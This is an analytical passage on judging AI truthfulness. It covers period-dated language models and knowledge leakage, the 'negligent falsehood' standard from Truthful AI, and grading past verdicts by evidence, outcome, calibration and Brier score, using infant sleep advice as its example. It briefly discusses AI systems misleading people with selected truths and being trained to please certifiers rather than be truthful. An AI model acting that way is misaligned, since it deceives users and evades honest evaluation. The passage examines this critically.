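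These models do reflect the limits of their period, at least for events. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how low a probability talkie assigned to the wording. Improbability rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested 2,344 events and found a similar rise in three dated models but not in a modern one. Neither test shows whether a dated model would judge a scientific claim as a well-informed person of the time would have. Imitating the style of the period is easier than judging claims in this way. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 imitated the style of the time much better than a modern one, but wrote less coherently.

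Knowledge from after a model's cutoff date also leaks into its training data. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answers about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to periodicals that began before 1913. The library catalogue had given later volumes the date of the first one. Even by a loose standard, such leaks affected at most 0.9% of later events in any model they tested. But a single leaked article reporting that a claim was overturned could spoil a test of that claim.

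A larger obstacle is that the models retain little. On a strict test, talkie recalled 34.5% of events from before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM recalled 6.2%. Such a model may fail to endorse a claim because the evidence for it was weak, or because the model never absorbed that evidence. TypewriterLM is also a poor stand-in for the specialists of 1913, since about 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library and only 0.13% from a collection of scientific papers.

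A better model, with a 1975 cutoff and good coverage of medical journals, could still be useful because researchers could ask it about infant sleep without later findings influencing its answer. That answer might help show whether a careful reader could have found the mistake then, though the choking story's popularity could bias the model too.

### What counts as a negligent falsehood?

An AI system that gives bad advice, like a person who does, may have had no way of knowing better. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard for AI systems that allows for this. They distinguish truthfulness, which means saying only what is true, from honesty, which means saying only what one believes. They prefer to judge truthfulness because it can be checked without working out what a machine believes. They also worry that a system rewarded for stating a falsehood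 could come to believe it and so pass an honesty test.

No system can be perfectly truthful, so Evans and colleagues would require systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard can rise as systems improve, and it can reasonably be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

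An AI system that recommended front sleeping for babies in 1956 would probably not have been negligent, because there was little evidence for or against it. In 1980, doctors were still overlooking the evidence, but a system that could read every medical paper would have had no such excuse, because the standard for negligence depends on what AI systems can do at the time.

A serious objection to any such standard is that it measures credibility rather than truth, because the certifier can only compare a system's statements with its own best judgement. Once developers train systems to pass, the training rewards whatever the certifier accepts, including its mistakes. In March 2020, a certifier that relied on the World Health Organization would have failed a system for saying that COVID-19 was airborne and passed one that denied it. A system that must avoid explicit falsehoods may also mislead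 people with carefully chosen truths, and users may trust it more because it is certified.

The objection is right about what certifiers can measure. But it weakens a rule against negligence less than it weakens a promise of truth, because negligence already depends on what the evidence showed at the time. Calling certified systems "credible" would at least let users know what they were getting, but it would not stop developers from training systems to please the judges.

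Evans and colleagues fear that political interests could capture the judges and use the standard for censorship or propaganda. Even honest judges might entrench the beliefs of their day. They recommend that AI systems be free to propose unorthodox theories, that the rules target only egregious untruths, and that judges not tie their rulings closely to precedent. If rulings were closely tied to precedent, a body that had approved front sleeping in 1956 might have kept penalising true claims about its risks long after 1970. But judges who can easily depart from precedent can also do so for political reasons. If they had to publish the evidence behind each ruling, outsiders could more easily tell a correction from censorship.

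### Three ways to grade a past verdict

A grader can judge a language model's verdict by the evidence the model had at the time or by whether the verdict turned out to be right. These methods can give different results, because a verdict that fit the evidence may later be overturned. A grader can also check whether the model's confidence matched its success rate over many verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence at the time | Later outcome |
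|---|---|---|
| Abramson, 1944: front sleeping is dangerous | Thin: counts without a comparison group | Right |
| Spock, 1956: babies are safer on their fronts | Thin: a plausible story about choking | Wrong |
| A baby-care book of 1980 that repeats Spock's advice | Against it: two published comparisons | Wrong |

Abramson and Spock had similarly weak evidence, but Abramson was right. Grading claims by outcome treats Spock and the 1980 book alike, though only the book ignored good evidence. Penalties based on these grades would be unfair and would encourage people to avoid any claim that might later be overturned, however useful it is now.

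Grading by evidence is fairer to the person who gave the verdict, but harder to do well. A grader who knows the outcome tends to overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. Grading by evidence can also be too lenient on a system that never looks for contrary evidence, because it will have little of it. The grader therefore has to count what the system could have found with reasonable effort. Whoever decides what the evidence supported may also share the mistake.

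Grades based on outcomes also depend on when the grader checks, though they seem more objective. In 1960, most paediatricians would have marked Abramson's warning as wrong. A claim that nobody retests never counts as a failure, which makes a system that deals with neglected subjects look more reliable than it is.

Checking a system's calibration across many claims avoids blaming it for one unlucky error. If a system held 100 independent claims at 95% and five were overturned, the failure rate matched its stated confidence. If it held them at 99%, five or more failures should happen only about 0.3% of the time, so it was almost certainly overconfident. The three verdicts on infant sleep are too few for this check, and none came with a credence.

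However, calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Suppose two systems judge the same 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The first gives every claim a credence of 95%. The second gives 900 of them a credence of 99%, and nine of these are false. It gives the other 100 a credence of 59%, and 41 of these are false. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user find the errors.

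The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between a system's credence in each claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. The first system scores 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, and the second scores 0.0331. A system does best, on average, by reporting its actual credence rather than exaggerating or hedging.

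The score still depends on outcomes, which can take decades to arrive. A grader can get an earlier indication by checking whether a system's confidence drops sharply more often than its own credences allow. This check is harder with language models because developers replace them every few months. A grader can compare a model's credence in a claim with its successor's only if someone recorded the earlier credence before the developer withdrew the model.
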